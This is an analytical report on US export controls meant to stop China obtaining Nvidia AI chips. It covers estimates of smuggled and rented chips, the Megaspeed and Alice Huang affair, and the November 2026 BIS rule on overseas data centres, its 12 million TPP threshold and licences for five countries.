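The rough agreement among the three studies is limited evidence, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about Chinese sellers for its second calculation. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons,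 but a sixfold difference is large. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia was only one of the routes, so total smuggling of at least a few hundred thousand H100e is plausible.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies had less reason to hide when they rented Nvidia chips abroad, because the arrangements were mostly lawful until BIS issued the rule anticipated in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. Some deals became public while the companies were still negotiating or building. In December 2025 the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, the equivalent of roughly 37,500 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

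ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a larger project in Malaysia. It planned to use 36,000 B200s, worth about $2.5 billion, through a cloud company called Aolani, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (March 2026). The full cluster would provide about 90,000 H100e, but Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, so most of the cluster did not yet exist.

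ByteDance and Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company, have reportedly used such data centres in Southeast Asia to train their main models, Doubao and Qwen, on leased Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* attributes this to the Financial Times. Because the operators were not Chinese, the deals fell outside BIS's headquarters test. A company can train a model abroad and then run it in China on Chinese chips, so it needs the foreign data centre only for training, the stage that benefits most from Nvidia hardware.

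Companies can train AI models on distant servers without much difficulty. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. On the reported facts, no chips had gone to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking whether a company had circumvented US controls.

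By 2026 Chinese companies dominated the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* by the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026). The Carnegie Endowment found that many had reserved computing power under contracts of five to seven years, so a change in US law would disrupt long-term plans as well as current training.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

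Rented computing power is even harder to estimate than smuggling. The cloud companies know who their customers are but do not publish the figures. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each project it could find, including clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and others in the United States and Europe. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. The median estimate was about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest single source of uncertainty was a cluster that the American company Oracle was building for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

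On those figures, renting gave Chinese companies more computing power than any other source, including Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, so renting added more than half to the computing power Chinese companies had at home. One reason for caution is that the million rented H100e are spread over many sites, so no company can use them all for one model. ChinaTalk also thought that delays over long-distance connections would probably prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training. This is doubtful, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same building, and a customer can copy its data there in advance, as the engineers with the hard drives did.

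*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a minimum of 670,000 H100e and a maximum of about 9 million. The minimum came from deals that journalists and companies had reported. For the maximum, Cassia King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that the main American chip designers had sold since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent chips out left about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that leading American AI companies were using left about 11 million. Further deductions brought the figure to about 9 million. King thought the true figure was probably near the minimum. The maximum is all the capacity that was available for anyone to rent, and Chinese customers would have had to outbid the rest of the world to get it.

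The table gives the main estimates for both routes. They do not overlap, because the smuggling figures exclude chips that remained abroad.

| Route | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
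| Rented | ChinaTalk | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Rented | King | Probably about 670,000 H100e | 670,000 to 9 million |

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The estimate predates the rule, so it shows roughly how much computing power Chinese companies stood to lose.

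### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also helped divert chips to China, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. That November, Nvidia made it an official cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another company registered in Singapore. She remained chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

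By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors. C4ADS cites press reports that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, the chips would have needed a licence under the headquarters test even if they never left Malaysia.

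Megaspeed's best-documented customer is Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The person said such prepayments are common between data-centre companies and their customers. Apex received a claim on some of the companies' assets as security. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its whole business, which had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit at the end of 2024. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

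Suspicions of smuggling rest largely on a shortfall in Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, around 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Nobody has publicly accounted for the missing chips, some of which could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that the count missed. Epoch AI's estimates allow for anything from none to all of them having gone to China.

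US authorities opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024, and Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. In June 2025, officials from both countries checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Huang formally left the company that August. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and denies diverting chips.

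The fraud charges against Li Ming do not name Megaspeed. According to The Hitavada, The Wall Street Journal reported on 21 November 2026 that Li had been deeply involved in the company and had taken part in major business decisions. If the report is right, a man whom prosecutors accuse of lying to a chip supplier also helped to run one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. That would not show that Megaspeed's own purchases involved similar lies.

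The Information has reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had ties to Alice Huang that enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That is well above Megaspeed's recorded imports of $4.6 billion, so it may include other buyers or later deliveries. "Sales to China" may also include chips that Chinese customers used abroad, so the $7 billion is not a sound estimate of smuggling.

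### The allegations about Alice Huang

At the end of October 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to a summary of the report in *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), surveillance had shown that she was close to Jensen Huang. President Trump had reportedly received a briefing on the findings and chosen not to act because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade with China. Later coverage said officials believed she was gathering information for the Ministry of State Security.

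China has called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication", and Reuters could not verify them independently. On 12 November, The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reported that she was living in Beijing. One source said security officials knew she was there, which would be consistent with either an intelligence connection or ordinary official interest in a citizen at the centre of an international scandal.

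Singapore's authorities investigated her over the suspected server offences, but not for espionage. AsiaOne's 25 November report mentions open investigations into Megaspeed and six people linked to it, but no charges against her or the company in either country. The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence therefore rests on what US officials have told reporters, and no court has examined it.

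On 8 November Jensen Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and The New York Times identified the woman as Alice Huang. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. The company said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or US national security, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). On 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* noted that the company gave no reason. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

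### The search for capacity before the rule

Chinese AI companies expected the scandal to bring tighter controls. On 12 November three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that companies were trying to secure Nvidia computing power outside China while they still could. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, and other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI developers were considering contacting the big rental providers in Southeast Asia for the same purpose.

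The companies were mainly worried about Congress. In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department power to regulate access to restricted technology over a network. The Senate had not yet acted on it, and the companies feared that the scandal would make it more likely to pass.

Two sources said that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted chips because buyers expected a wider crackdown. Reuters found procurement records showing that a Chinese university with deep military ties had bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, despite being on a US export blacklist.

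Four days after the Reuters report, BIS released its rule on overseas data centres without waiting for the Senate.

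## The November 2026 licence rule for overseas data centres

BIS released the rule on Monday 16 November 2026, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Officials had started work on it well before the allegations about Alice Huang became public, though the scandal may well have sped it up. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described the project in late August, two months before the allegations. Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the finished rule is 132 pages long, which would have been hard to draft in a fortnight. Shortly before the release, The Information called the rule "long-awaited" and noted that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

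### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

Some of those critics were cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the Commerce Department to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, had not done so. Sources told Axios that Bessent pressed Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room on 5 November (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). A Commerce spokesperson said no such conversation took place.

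In a second article that day, in *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) used six sources to describe what followed. The group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the proposed controls would start a trade war with China. President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion anyway, as he had in May and August. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. The sources who spoke about Lutnick were plainly tired of him, so this account gives one side of the argument.

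On 13 November, Bessent complained on the television channel CNBC that several departments had for months favoured adding Megaspeed to the Entity List but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. Catalini and Rugaber, in *Nvidia scandal sparks Trump Cabinet split*, called this an unusually public rebuke of a cabinet colleague. Bessent was not talking about the data-centre rule, which was still unpublished.

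Three days later, it emerged that Commerce had not written the data-centre rule. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The phrase makes no legal difference, because BIS still issued the rule under its own powers. Perhaps the Treasury wanted the credit, or Commerce wanted Beijing to know whose idea the rule was.

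Trump left for Asia on the day of the release, expecting to meet President Xi. He told reporters that one of his two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. He added that he understood both sides. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Trump had suggested Lutnick may have held back restrictions to protect relations with Beijing.

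BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect while the public could still comment and BIS could still change it. Federal agencies normally publish a proposal first. Johnson notes that they often reserve the faster procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual steps. BIS had also issued its chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as interim final rules.

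### Five questions for a supplier

The rule also introduces licences for five countries and tightens checks on chip factories, but its main novelty is a new section of the EAR, numbered 744.24. This is the end-use control on data centres. A supplier can work through it as five questions:

1. Is the item an AI chip, or equipment containing one, of a kind that the section covers?
2. Does the supplier know how the data centre will use it?
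3. Will the data centre serve a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau?
4. Will the computing power for such companies exceed 12,000,000 TPP, at one site or across linked sites?
5. Will the customer use that power for something other than a commercial recommender system?

If every answer is yes, the supplier needs a licence, whichever foreign country the data centre is in.

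### Which chips count

According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers AI chips (classification number 3A090) and the computers and other assemblies built around them (4A090). It also covers AI hardware that BIS classifies under a different number because it can encrypt data, along with the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

Classification number 3A090 covers both the most restricted chips and the less restricted category that BIS created in 2023, so it includes the H100, H200, A800 and B200. An overseas data centre that uses only H20s, which are just below the 2023 thresholds, seems to be outside section 744.24.

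Building the chips into a larger product does not remove the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster explain that suppliers cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of US parts if they know of a use that section 744.24 restricts. For example, if a manufacturer in South Korea installs American AI chips in a large machine, and the chips make up a tenth of its price, the manufacturer still needs a licence to ship the machine to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

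### What the supplier has to know

A seller's compliance depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian data centre in January after checking that all the centre's customers are European, and the centre signs up a large Chinese customer in June, Nvidia has not broken the rule, and the data centre is responsible for the licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The control also covers indirect access to computing power, which matters because cloud companies often rent from one another. A data centre in Johor might rent its chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to an AI company in Shanghai. The control would cover the Shanghai company's access even though the data centre's only contract is with the reseller.

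A chip seller is one step further removed from the Shanghai company and may never hear of it. The seller has to decide how much to ask, and will be relying on answers from people who want the chips.

### Whose computing it is

Country Group D:5 has more than twenty members, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea, although few of their companies rent AI chips on the scale that Chinese companies do. Whether Section 744.24 applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent, so it can cover a data centre in Norway. Johnson mistakenly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in the embargoed countries.

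A customer cannot avoid the control by using a foreign subsidiary. Section 744.24 treats Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, the same as Alibaba itself. The control appears not to cover a company that started in Shanghai but has moved both its headquarters and its top holding company to Singapore.

The licence requirement applies whatever the customer wants the chips for, apart from the exemption for recommender systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was concerned with computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to simulate crashes comes under the same requirement as an AI developer, because the chips could be used for either purpose.

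### The 12 million threshold

BIS did not try to control every rental. A licence is needed only when the data centre provides "significant" computing power, which section 744.24 sets at more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can provide 757 H100s, with a total of 11,984,824, and stay below the threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 full servers.

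Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

That allows about 333 B200s, or 41 full servers. The threshold is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips as they improve.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

The big Chinese rental deals are far above this threshold. The 15,000 B200s in Tencent's agreement with a Japanese provider total about 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be about 108 times the threshold, assuming one operator provides it at one site or linked sites. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in many countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

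A Chinese company could still do a fair amount of research below the threshold, or run a finished model for a great many users. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 757 H100s would need about five months. This estimate excludes the experiments before the final run, and the leading models of 2026 require much more computing.

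TPP measures speed, so section 744.24 limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not the total amount of work. A customer could run 757 H100s continuously for a year without reaching the threshold, but one that rented 758 for an afternoon would, on a literal reading, exceed it.

The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, each is well below the threshold, but together they are at 15.8 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the computing that serves everyone else. That advice makes most sense if BIS adds the customers together, so a cautious operator would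 do the same.

### Linked data centres

Section 744.24 adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Otherwise, an operator could avoid the licence requirement by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and renting all 7,000 to the same Chinese company. In Morrison Foerster's summary, linked data centers are networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unified whole. They can be far apart as long as they are digitally linked.

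Two sites in Malaysia, each with 500 H100s serving Chinese customers, would total 15.8 million TPP if they worked as one system. If they operated separately, each would have 7.9 million TPP and neither would exceed the threshold.

The definition is awkward for large cloud companies, whose main selling point is often that their data centres work together. An operator with twenty connected sites might have to add up its Chinese business across all of them, while a small operator with isolated buildings could serve far more Chinese customers without a licence. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for companies' comments to BIS.

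A customer might also split its business among operators. If a company in Shenzhen rents 700 H100s from each of five operators whose systems are not connected, each operator seems to stay below the threshold. The company could not easily train one large model this way, because the links between sites would be too slow, but it could run separate experiments or copies of a finished model.

### The exemption for recommender systems

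A recommender system chooses which videos, products or advertisements to show a user. Online shops and social media companies run some of the largest, often on the same chips that AI developers use. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security.

ByteDance clearly benefits from the exemption, since TikTok's appeal depends on how well it recommends the next video. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted consumer services in many countries for little gain in security.

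But the exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and a customer can change that use in minutes. A cluster used to recommend videos during the day could train a language model at night. Operators that rent out whole servers often cannot see what customers run on them, partly because customers don't want them to. Operators can ask for a written assurance and look for warning signs, such as an order for far more chips than a customer of that size would need.

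### When a data centre changes its customers

Many data centre owners bought their chips before the rule existed, or will buy them before they know who their customers will be. Section 744.24 therefore also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre abroad starts to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, the owner, operator or other party responsible for the change must obtain a licence.

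Morrison Foerster add that this holds even if the current holder of the chips played no part in the original sale. For example, the requirement would apply to a company that bought a second-hand cluster from a bankrupt Malaysian operator. BIS therefore claims authority over chips that left the United States, or a factory in Taiwan, years ago.

Bayu Compute, an invented Malaysian-owned company, bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for its data centre in Johor. Exports of the chips to Malaysia did not then require a licence based on destination, and Bayu had no Chinese customers. The table shows its business after the rule took effect, assuming that BIS adds customers together and excludes exempt recommender systems from the total.

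| Date | What happens | TPP that counts | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Bayu rents 600 H100s to a company in Shenzhen that trains language models | 9,499,200 | No |
| January 2027 | Bayu rents 300 more to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai retailer, for product recommendations | 9,499,200 | No |
| March 2027 | The retailer tells Bayu that it wants to train a chatbot on its 300 chips instead | 14,248,800 | Yes |

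In March the retailer's 300 H100s no longer qualify for the exemption, even though no chips move and Bayu gains no customers. Bayu has to obtain a licence before it agrees to the change. Otherwise, it could turn the retailer down or serve it from another site with no link to the first, where the 300 chips would total only 4,749,600 TPP.

If the retailer changes its plans without telling anyone, Bayu's position depends on what Bayu had reason to know. Nvidia has no new obligation for the chips it sold in 2024. If Bayu ordered more, Nvidia would have to ask about Bayu's customers. Under another part of the rule, exports to Malaysia now generally require a licence.

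### How officials review applications

Officials decide applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption for or against the applicant. By contrast, the January 2026 policy kept a presumption of denial for powerful chips sold to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, then, a Chinese company that wants to use H100s in Malaysia has a better chance if it rents them from a Malaysian operator than if its own subsidiary buys them.

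This approach makes some sense, because a landlord can cut off a tenant and BIS can threaten the landlord with the loss of future chips, while BIS has less leverage over a Chinese owner. But the approach does not fit well with BIS's argument that the danger comes from the trained model.

Under case-by-case review, the administration could refuse nearly every large application, or approve most of them with conditions, without issuing a new rule. Given the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick, the outcome may depend on whose department has more influence over the decisions.

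### Data centres inside the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule but to data centres "wherever located" in its description of section 744.24. Stan took the broader wording literally and reported that the licence requirement applies to "any data centre, anywhere".

The best reading of section 744.24 is that "wherever located" means any foreign country, including close allies such as Norway, and that the section does not cover chips that stay in the United States. It requires a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and under the EAR's definitions all three involve chips that leave the United States or are already abroad. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas, and the data centre rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the chips have not been exported, reexported or transferred in-country.

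BIS did not redefine renting computing power as an export, a change that would have extended the rule to American data centres. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old exclusion for cloud computing but does not overturn it. A Chinese company can therefore still rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under section 744.24, although other restrictions, such as those on weapons work, still apply. The Carnegie Endowment had warned of this outcome in May.

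Chips in the United States could still affect whether overseas chips need a licence. Suppose a cloud company provides a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Texas and another 500 in Malaysia, on one connected system. Only the chips in Malaysia can need a licence, but the words "wherever located" might allow BIS to count the ones in Texas towards the threshold. Companies with sites in both countries have good reason to ask BIS whether it would count them.

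### Dates and the 90-day deadline

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. Tang wrongly reported that it took effect on its release three days earlier. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) made a bigger mistake, reporting that the whole rule would take effect in 90 days.

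The 90-day grace period applies only to data centres that were providing Chinese companies, or others covered by the control, with computing power above the threshold before publication. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027. That is about four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so BIS will have little time to change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres before operators have to comply.

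Existing operators must obtain a licence by the deadline, and a pending application is not enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security says operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because a company that ignores a licence requirement normally faces penalties for the violation itself.

The reason may be that BIS has a weaker legal claim over services that continue unchanged. If a Malaysian data centre has rented 5,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2025, and changes nothing, it is hard to identify a new export, reexport or transfer that would need a licence. BIS can still deny the operator any more American chips, which could be worse than a fine for a company that has to replace its hardware every few years to remain competitive.

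### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Besides preparing for the deadline, existing operators have to worry about their past conduct. According to Wiley, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Wiley concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

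In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments open to dispute. It advises data-centre operators and cloud companies to assess their enforcement risk and consider raising their concerns with BIS.

Operators have a good case that ordinary rentals were lawful. The two advisory opinions support it, as does the narrow scope of BIS's May 2025 warning. BIS also requested comments on rental customers in October 2023, which would have been odd if a licence requirement already applied. The House of Representatives' vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members thought the Commerce Department lacked power over renting, though some may only have wanted to remove doubt.

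BIS would have a better argument about some of the largest deals. Since November 2023, the headquarters test has applied to whoever receives the chips. A Chinese company might choose the chips, pay for them in advance and have sole use of them for their entire working life, while a small local firm owns them on paper. BIS could then say that the Chinese company was the real recipient and that the rental contract was a disguise. That reasoning would not apply to a customer that rents a few hundred chips by the hour from a large cloud company, and many arrangements fall between these two.

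The answer affects more than the original sellers. The EAR forbid anyone to use, finance, store or service an item if they know that an earlier violation involved it. If BIS decided that a cluster in Malaysia had needed a licence in 2025 and never had one, the operator could have trouble running it lawfully, a bank might be unable to lend against it, and an engineer who knew its history could break the rules by repairing it. A licence obtained by 17 February for future services would not necessarily resolve these problems. Some operators may therefore hesitate to apply, because applying would reveal to BIS which Chinese customers they have been serving.

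## New licences for five countries and tighter checks on chip factories

Under the second part of the November rule, sellers have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. This requirement depends on the destination country, which is easier to check than what a seller knows about its customer's customers, the test for the data centre control. The third part covers chips still on order and limits the ways a factory can show that a customer's design is not a controlled AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security discussed only remote access in its press release, not these two parts.

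### Licences for shipments to and within the five countries

BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The licence requirement also covers transfers within each country. If Bayu Compute, the invented Malaysian operator, sells 200 of its old H100s to another Malaysian company, it now needs a licence, although neither company has a Chinese customer.

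Small buyers may find this harder than large ones. BIS has deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exception for small orders, as Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article in an investor newsletter. A university in Indonesia that wants a single H100 server therefore seems to need a licence.

### The exemption for American companies

A seller needs no licence under this part of the rule if the company that receives or uses the chips has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. The seller must still report the transaction. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the report, so if Nvidia ships chips to a Microsoft data centre in Johor, Nvidia files it. The reports are monthly and began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

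Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects the exemption to create two classes of operator in Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep adding chips, while local cloud companies and those from other countries, such as Japan or the Netherlands, have to apply for each licence and wait.

The exemption has a security argument behind it, since American courts and prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle much more easily than one in Johor, and a large American cloud company has a lot to lose from a smuggling case. But many Japanese and Dutch companies are no more likely to smuggle chips than American ones, so the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage that the risk of diversion doesn't fully explain.

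The exemption does not cover the control on data centres. The suppliers of Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor do not need a licence just because the chips are going to Malaysia, but they need one if they know that ByteDance will use more than 12 million TPP there for anything except recommending content.

### What evidence BIS gives for choosing these five

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes in the rule's summary that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but in the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a risk can be above normal and still be worth accepting. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), BIS does not break down its evidence by country, and the rule leaves open how much of the problem officials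 could solve by better enforcing existing controls.

Public evidence supports the choice of Malaysia and Singapore reasonably well. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures points to Malaysia, and the fraud case against Li Ming involves both countries. Even for these two countries, though, it would have been useful for BIS to explain its evidence, including how Malaysia's own permits have failed, if they have. EconoTimes reports that Malaysia has required these permits since July 2025 for powerful American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it.

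Brazil fits least well with the other countries on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why Brazil is included. It suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre planned by TikTok, which is under construction at the port of Pecém in the north-east.

The new licence requirement could matter for such a project. If ByteDance, TikTok's owner, received the chips itself, the headquarters test would already require a licence. But if a Brazilian company owned the chips and TikTok used them only to recommend videos, the headquarters test would not apply, and neither would the control on data centres, which exempts recommender systems. The licence requirement for Brazil appears to have no such exemption, so BIS would now have to approve the shipment. This is not evidence that anyone has diverted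 chips from Brazil.

BIS also left India off the list, which is puzzling because investigators at C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips to China through India as well as Malaysia. Officials may have intelligence about the five countries that they can't publish, or may have considered trade and diplomacy as well as smuggling. Companies can ask for the reasons in their comments on the rule.

### Adding countries and punishing evasion

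The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Treasury helped to write the rule but has no formal role in adding countries. Other officials had accused Lutnick of being too slow to act against Megaspeed.

BIS also says that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It would consider these measures against the country itself:

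- restrictions on what the United States imports from it;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status in the US export control system.

Foreign companies and people involved in the evasion could also end up on the Entity List or face a temporary ban on receiving US exports.

Import restrictions would be the most unusual of these, because they could hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A Thai maker of car parts could lose American customers because its government had failed to stop chip smuggling. A lower export status could also affect other industries, since BIS uses its country groups to decide who needs licences for many other goods.

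BIS has promised only to consider these steps, and its summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. The term could cover a government that ignores warnings about a smuggler, or one that has too few customs officers. This vagueness gives American officials room to bargain, but makes it harder for other governments to know when they have done enough.

### How a chip factory decides what it is making

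Controls on finished chips do little to stop a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and has a foreign factory make it. Most chip designers, including Nvidia, send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung. US rules call the foundry a "front-end fabricator", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains. A second company often packages and tests the chips.

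The manufacturer may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. BIS's foundry rule of January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, notes that contracts can forbid a factory to analyse a customer's design file, and that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

A designer could also get around the checks by ordering four pieces of silicon with 20 billion transistors each and having another company combine them in one package. The package would have 80 billion transistors, as many as an H100, but no single piece would look unusual to the factory.

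BIS wanted to rely on facts that companies could verify. A factory knows which manufacturing generation it used, and it can work out the number of transistors with the packaging company. BIS therefore presumes that any processor made with the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, or a later one, is a controlled data-centre chip. Unless someone overcomes that presumption, the factory needs a licence wherever a real AI chip would need one, even if the processor is for a car.

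The 2025 rule gave factories three ways to overcome the presumption. The November rule removes two of them for some designers, according to the South Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The change affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in any of the five newly listed countries.

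| Way to overcome the presumption | Designer in Norway with Norwegian owners | Designer in Malaysia or China |
|---|---|---|
| The designer is on BIS's approved list or has authorised status | Available | Available |
| The factory packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Available | Removed |
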